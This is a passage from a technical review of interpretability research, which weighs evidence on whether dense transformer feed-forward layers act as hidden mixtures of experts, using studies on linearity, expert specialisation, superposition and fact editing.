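| Oldfield and colleagues' MxD for GPT-2 Small | All 3,072 hidden neurons, usually with one common expert | 100% | The other 31 of 32 active experts |

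The common expert in the last row emerged from ordinary training without being designed. The gate sent every token in a sample prompt to the same top expert, so the other active experts could specialise. Oldfield and colleagues largely prevented this by choosing k at random between 16 and 48 during training, instead of fixing it at 32, and the error hardly rose. So a common expert is convenient but not essential, at least in a layer whose hidden units are always on anyway.

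In the other two designs, the always-on part clearly improved the copy. This suggests an alternative to the hidden-expert description, namely that a feed-forward layer is mostly one computation applied to every token, perhaps a largely linear one, plus a sparse remainder. Paulo and colleagues suspect that the skip connection helps because the features no longer have to reproduce the layer's linear part. They didn't test this, but suggest comparing the skip connection's learned map with the best linear fit to the layer.

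### How much of a layer is linear

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured the linear part directly. For every feed-forward layer of three small models, he computed the linear map (plus a constant) that best predicts the layer's outputs from its inputs on Wikipedia text, then measured how much of the variance it explained on held-out text. The medians are calculated from his results for each model's 12 layers, which he numbers from 0 to 11.

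| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 22% | 62% | 99.6% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 45% | 80% | 99% | 71% |
| Llama-160M | 37% | 50% | 98% | 42% |

Layers vary widely in how linear they are on real text. In GPT-2 Small, layer 2 is 99.6% linear and layer 8 only 22%. Different layers are linear in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, even though the two models have the same width, depth and activation function. This suggests that training, rather than architecture, determines how linear a layer becomes.

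High percentages of explained variance can mislead because the measure weights each output coordinate by its variance. In an early layer of GPT-2 Small, one coordinate has about 100 times the median variance, so predicting it well raises the score far more than predicting a typical coordinate equally well.

*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports an extreme example of the same problem. In a model with 768 dimensions, 8 directions account for 95% of the variance, but keeping only those 8 raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

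Running the model with the linear map in place avoids this problem. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, did this for one layer at a time in larger models:

| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 117.9% |
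| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The test for GPT-2 Medium left out the first layer, where Balogh describes the damage as catastrophic. He concludes that most feed-forward computation is nearly linear. But a small rise in perplexity can also mean that the model barely depends on that layer, whatever the layer computes. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how much perplexity rises when the layer is removed. In GPT-2 Small, Whipp found that the middle layers are the least linear, with only 22% to 40% of the variance explained in layers 5 to 9. Balogh found that replacing middle layers of GPT-2 Medium raises perplexity only slightly. The two models differ in size, but the contrast suggests that a small rise in perplexity doesn't establish that a layer is nearly linear.

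Balogh also trained a gate that sends each token either to the linear map or to the full layer, which makes a mixture of two very unequal experts. In GPT-2 Medium, the gate could send 25% to 56% of tokens through the linear map while raising perplexity by less than 1%. But random routing could also keep the increase that small. If using the map for every token raises perplexity by 2%, using it for a random 40% should raise it by only about 0.8%. The gate was also only slightly better than chance at identifying the tokens that need the full layer. These results show little sign of a clean split between linear and non-linear tokens.

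The savings from single layers also don't simply add up. *Variance Is Not Importance* replaced whole transformer blocks, including attention, with linear maps in Mistral 7B. Replacing only the last block raised perplexity by 1.71. As the number of replaced blocks grew to five, the share of variance explained by the linear fit fell from 94% to 60%, and perplexity rose by 151. Errors accumulate, and each replacement changes the inputs to later blocks, as it would with sparse students.

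### Linear part or hidden experts?

These measurements support the rival description only for some layers. A linear map explains 71% of the variance in layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Boix-Adsera tested middle layers of two other Pythia models, and if those layers are about as linear, much of what his students learned may have been linear. Even then, his best student for Pythia-70M must have captured far more than a linear map could, because it missed only 2.28% of the variance. In the middle of GPT-2 Small, the linear part is too small for the rival description to fit, unless the always-on part is itself strongly non-linear.

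The linear map's error doesn't seem to have a simple form either. Whipp added a small layer that computes 16 products of pairs of input directions. This addition explained less than one more percentage point of the variance in the median layer, and at most 13 points in any layer. The result doesn't refute Boix-Adsera's theorem for polynomials, because the theorem allows each of thousands of features to have its own products.

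The two descriptions also overlap. Boix-Adsera's first theorem shows that a few experts can compute a linear map if the inputs combine few directions. A student can therefore reproduce the linear part of a layer either with one matrix that runs on every token or with experts that change from token to token. For a layer with 4d neurons, the matrix has an eighth as many weights as the layer, so neither way takes many parameters, and we can't infer which description is right from how well the student performs.

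A useful test would be to subtract the best linear fit from the layer's outputs and train sparse and dense students on what remains. If the sparse students kept their advantage, the non-linear part would have sparse structure of its own. Otherwise, the hidden experts would mainly be another way of computing a linear map.

The linear part would have to be fitted exactly, because gradient descent can miss it. On one layer of GPT-2 Small, Whipp's linear map explained only about 25% of the variance after 3,000 training steps, and it needed about 50,000 steps to reach the exact solution's 95%. Plain transcoders may struggle for the same reason, and a skip connection trained by gradient descent may not end up as the best linear map.

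### What a good copy proves

Boix-Adsera describes distillation as a way to test whether a proposed structure is sufficient to reproduce a model's behaviour. If a sparse student reproduces a layer almost perfectly on ordinary text, its structure is sufficient, but the original layer may work differently.

A skip transcoder can copy a feed-forward layer fairly accurately with 32 active features, while an MxD copies the same kind of layer with every hidden neuron active, so they can't both describe the original layer's mechanism.

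Boix-Adsera's hypothesis, read literally, concerns only approximation, so an accurate copy is enough to support it. The further claim that a dense layer works internally as a mixture of experts needs more evidence. He comes close to making that claim when he writes that his method effectively finds subcircuits within feed-forward layers, but the subcircuits he finds are in the student, whose neurons are new rather than taken from the dense layer.

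Interventions can provide stronger evidence. If the student's features match something in the layer, then adding or removing one feature in the input should change the student's and the layer's outputs in the same way, even for combinations of features that are rare in text. Steering experiments like those of Oldfield and colleagues show that changing an expert in the replacement changes the text the model writes. They don't test whether the original layer's output changes in the same way, so they don't show that the layer contains that expert.

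Even a small error can hide an important difference between a transcoder and the layer it replaces. Dunefsky and colleagues warn that a transcoder's errors may lose key information, and their full transcoder performed worse than the original layer on a task involving years. When this information is lost, explaining the transcoder explains only part of what the model does.

### Splitting the original weights

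Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this problem by breaking up the layer's own weights instead of training new ones. Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025. They look for components P₁, …, P_n that add up to the original weights W,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n,

and train them so that each input needs only a few. For that input, the model should behave almost the same when the other components are removed. Because the components add up to W, nothing in the original layer is missing and nothing has been added. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed a version that is easier to scale, in which every component is a matrix of rank one.

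Parameter decomposition lies between regrouping and imitation. Regrouping also splits the original weights, but only into groups of whole neurons. In a parameter decomposition, one component can contain small parts of many neurons, and a neuron can belong to many components. A layer whose neurons don't form groups could therefore still split into sparsely used parts. Such a split would be better evidence of hidden experts than any trained copy, because the experts would be made of the layer's own weights.

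Such decompositions are hard to find because their parts must add up. Boix-Adsera says he can go beyond toy models because his student models don't have to meet this requirement.

His first theorem shows how much the requirement matters. For a linear layer A, the expert for direction v̂ᵢ applies the matrix Av̂ᵢv̂ᵢᵀ, leaving out the factor k. If the dictionary consists of d orthogonal directions, these matrices add up to exactly A, so the experts are a parameter decomposition. With 10,000 random directions in 1,024 dimensions, they add up to roughly ten times A, so the experts are no longer a parameter decomposition, although each still gives the correct output for its own direction and a few of them together can approximate the layer well.

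## Do the experts correspond to anything recognisable?

Even an exact split of a layer's weights into sparsely used parts would not show what each part does. The word "expert" can mean a unit that a router selects for only a few inputs, or a unit whose function a person can name, and a unit can fit one definition without fitting the other. Suppose text covers 1,000 narrow topics and a layer assigns them at random to 50 experts, 20 topics each. If every token needs only the expert for its topic, the layer is very sparse, but the best description of an expert is a list of 20 unrelated topics. Conversely, a unit that tracks each token's position in its sentence is easy to name but runs on every token.

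Boix-Adsera's hypothesis requires only sparse selection. To make a model easier to understand, the hidden experts must also have functions that people can recognise.

### Looking for functions in groups of neurons

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* looked for such functions in T5. It used MoEfication to sort the neurons in each ReLU layer into 16 groups, without changing the model. For comparison, it examined Switch Transformer, a similar model trained with 16 experts in every second layer.

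The researchers wrote 576 yes-or-no tests. Of these, 529 are about which of two senses a word has in a sentence, 39 are about whether a factual statement is true, and 8 come from standard language tasks, such as judging film reviews. To score a neuron on a test, they took its highest activation in each sentence and measured how well these values separated the "yes" sentences from the "no" sentences. They counted the top 1% of neurons in a layer as specialised for that test.

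The best neurons in the trained models scored much higher than the best ones in models with random weights. Two tests of the same kind also shared more specialised neurons than two tests of different kinds. However, some neurons did well on both facts and tasks.

The researchers then checked whether specialised neurons are concentrated in the same groups. For each kind of test, they counted how often a group's neurons appeared among the specialised ones. They called the group functional if random placement would produce a count that high less than 0.1% of the time. The table gives the share of groups that were functional.

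| Model | Groups | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random weights | Random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5, trained | Random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, trained | MoEfication | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, trained | Random | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, trained | Its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

Many random groups pass because the calculation treats the tests as independent, although the same neurons do well on many of them. The fair comparison is therefore with random groups in the trained model. For word senses, random groups pass three quarters as often as MoEfication's groups do, so most of that result doesn't depend on the grouping. For tasks, the grouping makes a large difference.

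Even the functional groups hold only a minority of the relevant neurons. In T5, the average functional group for tasks contains 3.3 times as many specialised neurons as it would if they were spread evenly across the 16 groups, which is about a fifth of the layer's total.

MoEfication tends to group frequently active neurons together, which may again explain part of the result, because a neuron that is inactive on nearly every test sentence can't score well.

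### Damaging the groups and watching them form

To test whether the model's performance depends on the groups, the researchers split each T5 layer more finely, into 96 groups, and added random noise to the groups that scored highest on four tasks. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of the groups they counted in the whole model, cut average accuracy by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Above 6%, noise in whole groups did more damage than noise in the same number of individually chosen high-scoring neurons.

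They conclude that the neurons in a group cooperate. But they compared the chosen groups with individual neurons, not with randomly chosen groups, so disturbing any set of neurons that are active together might do similar damage. Accuracy also fell on five tasks that weren't used to choose the groups, which suggests that the groups do something many tasks need rather than specialising.

The researchers restricted the last four layers of Switch Transformer to certain experts and fine-tuned the model. Its average score on seven tasks varied only slightly: 74.5 with only the functional experts, 73.2 with no restriction and 72.8 with an equal number of other experts.

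They also trained both models from scratch and tracked how the groups ranked on each test. The group rankings stabilised after about 15% of training, and the rankings of individual neurons after about 75%. Averages over many neurons fluctuate less, but this can't fully explain the difference, because random groups of the same size stabilised more slowly than the real ones. For T5, however, they took the groups from the finished model and traced them back through training. This shows that neurons that end up together develop early as a group, but not that anyone could have found the groups at that stage.

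Evidence from larger models is mixed. In SwiGLU models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found many neurons whose activity varied strongly between tasks, which supports the finding of specialised neurons. But DOT-MoE had losses in models of that size even with groups learned for the purpose, which counts against the idea that such neurons form self-contained groups. In OLMoE, routing settled before the ranking of neurons did, as in T5, but specialisation by subject occurred mainly in neurons within the experts.

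### Experts for unrelated things

Models built with experts are a useful check on what to expect from experts hidden in dense layers. If training with a router doesn't produce specialists, there is less reason to expect them in a layer trained without one.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) starts from the fact that text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle many. These could be related topics, such as anatomy and diseases, which together make up a domain like medicine. Alternatively, each expert could handle unrelated topics, which the paper calls superposed specialisation.

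They give two reasons to expect an expert to cover unrelated topics. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, just as features share dimensions in superposition. Second, developers usually train MoE models to use all experts about equally. If a training batch covers few subjects, this balancing spreads each subject over many experts. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and so presumably cover many subjects, unless the balancing applies to smaller parts of a batch. The first reason could also apply to hidden experts, but the second can't, because a dense layer has no router to balance.

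Lasy and colleagues first tested whether SAE features predict which experts the router chooses. For each expert, they fitted a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the active features to estimate the probability that the router will choose that expert. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. In one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that activates 4 of 32 experts per layer, predictions from the features scored 0.73. Predictions from the current and previous tokens scored 0.36, so routing depends on much more than the identity of those two tokens.

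A good score is unsurprising, because the router is linear and any accurate linear description of its input should predict its choices. A comparison at equal sparsity is more informative. When the model's own vectors were reduced to their largest coordinates, as many as there were active features, they scored 0.59, which was lower than the features' score. The features also did better in three of the other four layers tested.

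The next step was to find the features that matter most for each expert. If r_i is again expert i's row in the router, the expert's margin is

margin_i(x) = r_i·x − (the k-th highest score among the other experts),

which is positive when the router selects the expert. Suppose feature f has strength z_f and direction v_f. If the features describe the router's own input and expert j has the k-th highest score among the others, removing f lowers the margin by about

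z_f · v_f·(r_i − r_j).

Lasy and colleagues estimated this effect for every feature and looked for features that support an expert mainly on the tokens it receives. They had a language model describe each expert's 20 most important features, then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with 1 if each expert covered a single cluster and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. One expert responded to both C/C++ preprocessor directives and spices and herbs.

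Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections but far from single-topic. The expected value of 1 is a strict standard, though, because 50 clusters may divide a domain like medicine into several parts, in which case an expert devoted to medicine would span more than one cluster.

RouterInterp, the method built on these findings, gives a language model examples for 45 features per expert and asks for one description of when the router selects the expert. A second language model then uses the description to judge whether the router selects the expert for new passages. In gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 score was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a list of the expert's most common tokens and 0.26 for always answering yes. The gain over the token list is about 65%, though the conference abstract of *RouterInterp* reported 57%. With a slightly different SAE, the expert had processed only 47%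 of the passages that matched its description. Even a description based on 45 features therefore gives only a rough idea of what an expert does.

Other researchers have found experts that look specialised, and Lasy and colleagues discuss two cases: experts that favour particular languages, and a small set whose removal switches safety refusals on or off. They reply that an expert can matter for Spanish even if Spanish is only a small part of what it handles. Their measurements support this reply, but it also means that an expert with no single function can still be useful for controlling one behaviour.

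### Experts for everything

Some experts may not correspond to a subject because the model uses them for all subjects. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions from MMLU into nine domains and recorded how OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B routed them. For each domain they listed the k experts with the highest average routing weight. When they compared the lists for two domains, on average about 87% of the experts on either list were on both.

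The experts that rank consistently high across domains have been called a standing committee, which usually has one to four members per layer. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts receive 70.5% of the routing weight. That is only slightly more than an even split would give them if the same experts always ran, because the model activates six routed experts per token and any four of a fixed, equally weighted six would receive 67%. The finding is therefore mainly that the same experts run for every domain.

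The method may explain much of that overlap, because by default Wang and colleagues recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end in the same words whatever the subject, and the same final token could activate the same experts in all nine domains.

They repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but most of the members were different. The paper does not count the overlap, but in its results the committees in the 14 reported layers have 28 members in total, of which 8 also belong to the same layer's MMLU committee. Chance would give about one. Some experts seem to be widely used, but most committee members change with the kind of text.

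Wang and colleagues blocked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. In the three layers they highlight, this reduced the share of correct MMLU answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model gave no answer to over a third of questions. They acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with blocking other experts. Based on examples, they suggest that committees handle grammar and the framing of questions, since words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" often activate the same members. If so, these experts would resemble the frequently used groups in T5 and the shared experts that some designs include deliberately.

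### Designing experts to be readable

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) try to build interpretability into the model. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU experts and a router that favours the experts likely to have the fewest active neurons. They tested it on chess, where neurons can be checked against known properties of the board. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property, and reconstruction measures how well the neurons recover the whole position. All models use the same number of active parameters.

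| Model | Validation loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Monet, better of two versions | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts already account for nearly all of the gain in coverage. Most of MoE-X's further gain in reconstruction comes from ReLU, which raises the score to 0.829 without the new router. ReLU also reduces active neurons per token from about 4,091 to 166. However, the coverage and reconstruction scores describe neurons inside the experts, so they are not evidence that a whole expert has a recognisable function.

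On ordinary text, the small MoE-X model's neurons were about as easy to describe as SAE features from GPT-2 Small, and the medium model's were easier. The small model's perplexity on web text was 19.4, compared with 22.8 for GPT-2 Small, but it used 180 million active parameters instead of 124 million. A Switch Transformer of the same size reached 18.4, so making the neurons easier to describe raised perplexity slightly.

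Monet, designed by Park and colleagues, uses a very large number of experts. According to Lasy and colleagues, its developers showed that routing becomes easier to interpret as the number of experts grows. In the chess test, Monet's loss was slightly lower than the dense model's, but its neurons were less readable. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet, like PEER, chooses experts by combining partial scores, which makes the experts' scores depend on each other. Their result is weak evidence about how readable Monet is on text, because they developed a competing design and tested Monet only in small chess models.

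*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer, MoWE, in which each expert receives the whole input but contributes to only one output coordinate, so experts can't overwrite each other. In an ordinary MoE layer, every expert can affect all d output coordinates. The paper's language models have 19 layers, each with 768 experts of eight neurons, and activate 38 experts per token.

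To measure readability, they had a language model describe each coordinate from passages that activate it strongly, then rate how well the description fitted new passages. A vague description may fit almost anything, so they also rated it against passages for other coordinates. If r is the score with the right description and q the score with a description borrowed from another coordinate, then

specificity = (r − q)/(1 − q).

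| Model | r | q | Specificity | Evaluation loss | Total parameters | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 2.452 | 103.5 million | 133.2 million |
| Standard MoE | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 2.220 | 363.7 million | 137.8 million |
| MoWE | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 2.417 | 274.2 million | 133.4 million |

Without the correction, the standard MoE would look the most readable, because its descriptions fit their own passages well. However, they fit other coordinates' passages almost as well. MoWE's specificity is slightly higher than the 0.489 of an SAE trained on the dense model, but the difference is within the margin of error.

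MoWE gains this readability but has a higher loss than a standard MoE, equivalent to about 22% higher perplexity, while using only 3% less computation. The comparison also doesn't show that standard experts are unreadable, because each coordinate corresponds to one expert in MoWE but mixes the outputs of many in the standard MoE.

### Hidden experts without names

Most experts in OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and the other MoE models don't seem to have a single subject, even though these models were trained with a router. We therefore shouldn't assume that the hidden experts of a dense layer do. This applies most directly to methods that split a layer into tens or hundreds of groups, because each group is so large that it has to cover many topics.

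Boix-Adsera's students are less crowded, with at least 10,000 experts of one neuron each. The closest evidence about such small experts comes from transcoders, whose features are often easy to describe. But SAE features from random transformers can be easy to describe too. To test whether the students' experts reflect something the model learned, researchers could use the correction for vague descriptions to score both these experts and those of students that copy a randomly initialised layer.

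Accurate names don't necessarily explain what a layer does, either. Mankash and colleagues traced how a MoWE model completes "A right angle is 90" with "degrees". They found four active coordinates, in four layers, with fitting labels such as "measurement numbers", and each affected the next as expected. Switching off all four lowered the probability of "degrees" only from 0.715 to 0.670, so most of the prediction didn't depend on them.

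## What hidden experts would mean for storing and retrieving information

Feed-forward layers hold most of a dense model's weights, so much of the model's information about the world probably depends on them. Before Boix-Adsera proposed hidden experts, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had developed and tested an account of how these layers store information. In this account, presented in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, every neuron is one entry in a memory.

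### Neurons as keys and values

A key-value memory stores pairs of vectors. It compares a query with every key and returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. A feed-forward layer does the same if x is the query, each neuron's input vector b is a key and its output vector a is the value. But memory networks apply a softmax to all the matches together, while a feed-forward layer applies ReLU or a similar function to each match separately.

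For example, suppose a model has to name the city where the Louvre stands. In the vector for "the Louvre", the first coordinate is 1 because the museum is in France, and the second is 1 because it is a sight in a capital city. Neuron 1 reads the first coordinate and neuron 2 reads the second. Write each neuron's value as the amount by which it raises the scores of the words "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome":

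a₁ = (2, 3, 0)

a₂ = (2, 0, 3)

Neuron 1 alone would score Lyon highest, and neuron 2 alone would score Rome highest. Together they output (4, 3, 3), which scores Paris highest, so the layer retrieves the right city although neither neuron stores it.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 65% to 80% of the passages fitted a pattern. In the lower layers, the passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. However, these 25 passages were selected from a collection of over 100 million tokens, so they reveal little about a neuron's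 weaker and much more frequent activations.

Geva and colleagues interpreted the values by multiplying each output vector by the matrix that the model uses to score words. They then checked whether the highest-scoring word was the one that came next in the passage that most activated the neuron. The words matched for up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% by chance, but almost never matched in the first ten layers. Keys and values are therefore linked, but few neurons directly predict the word that follows their pattern.

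Most predictions came from combinations of neurons, as in the Louvre example. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's highest-scoring word was not the top-scoring word for any single neuron. In the remaining cases, it was usually a common word such as "the". So even the data behind the key-value account doesn't support the idea that each neuron holds one fact.

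Individual neurons may still be useful units for interpretation. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) implies that replacing neurons with a learned dictionary makes a model only slightly easier to interpret.

### What changes when the entries are experts

*Towards A Unified View of Sparse Feed-Forward Network* (Liu, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) shows that memories and mixtures of experts (MoEs) have the same mathematical form. An MoE layer is a wide memory cut into blocks, and the router's weight for a block scales all the values in it. Designs differ in how many neurons share a router weight, and in whether the layer selects blocks by their own keys or with a separate router. Boix-Adsera's student models use blocks of one neuron and a separate router.

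In this reading, the router's row for an expert is the address, and a small function is stored there instead of a fixed vector. Suppose the only French cities are Paris and Lyon, and a single expert with two neurons handles French places. One neuron computes ReLU(x₂) and has the value (4, 0, 0), and the other computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and has the value (0, 4, 0). For the Louvre, with x = (1, 1), the expert outputs (4, 0, 0), which means Paris. For a French sight outside the capital, with x = (1, 0), it outputs (0, 4, 0), which means Lyon. The same address can therefore give different answers for different inputs, which a single neuron can't do because its value can only become stronger or weaker.

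The difference is smaller for experts with one neuron. In Boix-Adsera's proof for linear maps, each expert always outputs the same direction, and x only scales it. A layer of such experts gets its flexibility from the huge number of combinations the router can choose. His hypothesis is about approximating a layer's output, and his experiments don't test whether the experts are where a model stores its knowledge.

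### More functions than neurons

A dense layer could contain more hidden experts than it has neurons. Superposition allows a vector to represent more features than it has dimensions. A layer can similarly compute more functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a layer whose inputs are binary features, only a few of which are active (equal to 1) at once. The layer has to compute whether both features in each pair are active (their logical AND). The obvious method uses one neuron per pair to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

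Their construction needs far fewer. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and computes

ReLU(number of active features in its subset − 1),

which is above zero only if at least two of its features are active. To find out whether features A and B are both active, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

This example uses numbers that are not from the paper. If each of 10,000 neurons reads each of 1,000 features with a probability of 5%, about 25 neurons read any given pair of features. Suppose that only features A, B and C are active.

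| Pair | Correct answer | Expected average of the neurons that read the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both active) | 1 | 1.05 |
| A and D (one active) | 0 | 0.10 |
| D and E (neither active) | 0 | 0.007 |

The errors come from interference. Some of the neurons that read A and D also read B or C, and they respond to those features instead. A cutoff at 0.5 still gives the right answer for nearly every pair, so 10,000 neurons compute almost half a million functions.

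The 25 neurons for a pair work like a small expert, but each neuron belongs to more than 1,200 of these sets, so no division of the neurons into separate groups could isolate each set. This may be one reason regrouping a real layer's neurons works poorly even when a new sparse layer can imitate that layer well.

An MoE layer could instead give every pair its own neuron. With A, B and C active, it would run 3 of its 499,500 neurons, while the dense layer runs about 73 of its 10,000. Giving each pair its own neuron therefore reduces the number of active neurons by a factor of about 24 but multiplies the total by about 50. Boix-Adsera's students may need 10,000 or more experts for the same reason, although larger students could do better simply because they can memorise more.

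The trick depends on having few active features. If 160 of the 1,000 features were active, the same number as in the SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the averages for the three kinds of pair would be about 9, 8 and 7. Individual pairs would also vary randomly by about half a unit, because each has a different set of 25 neurons, so no cutoff would separate the three kinds reliably. A wider layer with fewer connections per neuron would reduce the problem.

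Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are in superposition, the number grows roughly as √m. For deep networks that carry out m logical operations per step, their construction needs about m^(2/3) neurons per layer, because extra layers must remove the interference before it builds up.

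These results describe how layer size grows but don't give sizes for real layers. The proof for separate inputs uses on the order of (log m)⁸/ε² neurons for m features and an error of ε. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, that is over 5 million neurons for 1,000 features before dividing by ε², or ten times as many as the obvious method needs. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real features may take more than two values and may not all be sparse.

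A wide enough layer with random weights provably makes every pairwise AND readable without any training. Being able to read a function from a layer is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the same warning about small trained models. This complicates the search for hidden experts, because a function readable from a dense layer may have no effect on the model's output.

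In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea from logic gates to whole small neural networks packed into a larger one. They found that the number that fits depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. Each expert in an MoE layer is a small network, so this setting is closer to the hypothesis than logic gates are, but the result still comes from a constructed network and not from measuring a trained one.

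### How much a layer can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to prove an upper limit on how many features a layer can handle. Suppose a layer must be able to rearrange m features into any order, depending on its weights. There are m! possible orders and each requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, this is about 18.5 million bits. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so it would fall just short with one bit per weight. With 16 bits per weight, it could rearrange at most about 12 million features.

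The same kind of bound holds for layers that must be able to compute any chosen list of pairwise ANDs, even if some errors are allowed. For a layer with n neurons, n × n weights and a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of functions can grow at most in proportion to n²/log n. The number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with n. A layer can therefore represent far more features than it can compute, and counting the features in its activations doesn't tell us how many functions it computes.

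The all-pairs layer from Hänni and colleagues appears to beat this limit when m is large. But it always computes the same functions, and whoever reads the result has to choose between them. Adler and Shavit require the layer itself to select the functions and to write the results in superposition, ready for the next layer.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, using about √m′·log m′ neurons for m′ ANDs. When each input affects few outputs, the construction assigns each output a set of neurons, called a "computational channel", and sends the relevant inputs there. The channels overlap. They are the closest thing in the theory to hidden experts, because each has its own function but shares its neurons. Adler and Shavit report that later work found similar channels in toy networks trained in the ordinary way. The construction becomes impractical when many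 features are active, because v active features multiply its size by about v·2ᵛ·log m. For ten active features, v·2ᵛ is 10,240.

The limit applies to students as well as dense layers. Routing reduces the number of weights each token uses, but the full set of weights must still store the information that specifies every function. If a dense layer uses most of its capacity, a faithful student can't store much less information than the layer does, however few neurons the student activates. How close real layers come to their capacity is unknown.

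### Finding and editing single facts

The key-value account led researchers to look for the neurons that hold particular facts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, including two influential results from 2022. Dai, Dong and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons", whose activations strongly affect the model's answer to a factual prompt. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name until the model gets the answer wrong, then restores one internal vector at a time to see which bring the right answer back. Their traces pointed to particular feed-forward layers.

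Meng and colleagues then changed single facts by editing one such layer, with a method called ROME. Let z be the vector of neuron activations for the subject, so the layer outputs Az. To make it output a new vector v, one can replace A with

A′ = A + (v − Az)zᵀ/‖z‖².

Multiplying A′ by z gives exactly v. ROME refines this formula so that the edit disturbs other inputs less.

In the Louvre example, z is (1, 1) and Az is (4, 3, 3). To move the museum to Rome, we could choose v = (3, 3, 5). The edit changes neuron 1's value to (1.5, 3, 1) and neuron 2's to (1.5, 0, 4). If the Eiffel Tower activates the same two neurons, the edit moves it to Rome too, because the layer produces the same output for both subjects.

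The formula works whatever the layer did before the edit. Even if Az were zero because the original fact came from a different layer, the edit would still produce v. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can influence the answer, but not that it stored the original fact.

This helps explain what Hase and colleagues found in 2023. Causal tracing gave no useful guidance on which layer to edit when replacing a fact, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had not located the fact. In one variant of the task, tracing results did relate to editing success, but knowing which layer was edited predicted success far better. Defenders of tracing can fairly reply that locating a fact is different from changing it, since an edit can override a fact without touching its source. But this also means that successful edits can't confirm what tracing finds.

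Niu and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024. They used the same editing methods to change how models handle grammar, such as the agreement between a determiner and its noun. They concluded that the knowledge-neuron account is at best an oversimplification, and that the patterns in feed-forward weights do not amount to knowledge. The dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge, because a neuron that responds to "these" and favours plural nouns still fits the key-value description. Boix-Adsera's hypothesis doesn't depend on that definition, since his experts can compute grammar as well as facts.

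A few active units can compute something without being the only place where the model stores it. In the layer with 10,000 neurons, only about 25 help compute whether A and B are both active. Deleting one of them would lower the result from 1.05 to about 1.01, so no single neuron is essential. Deleting all 25 would remove the function, but would also slightly weaken the results for about 30,000 other pairs that share those neurons.

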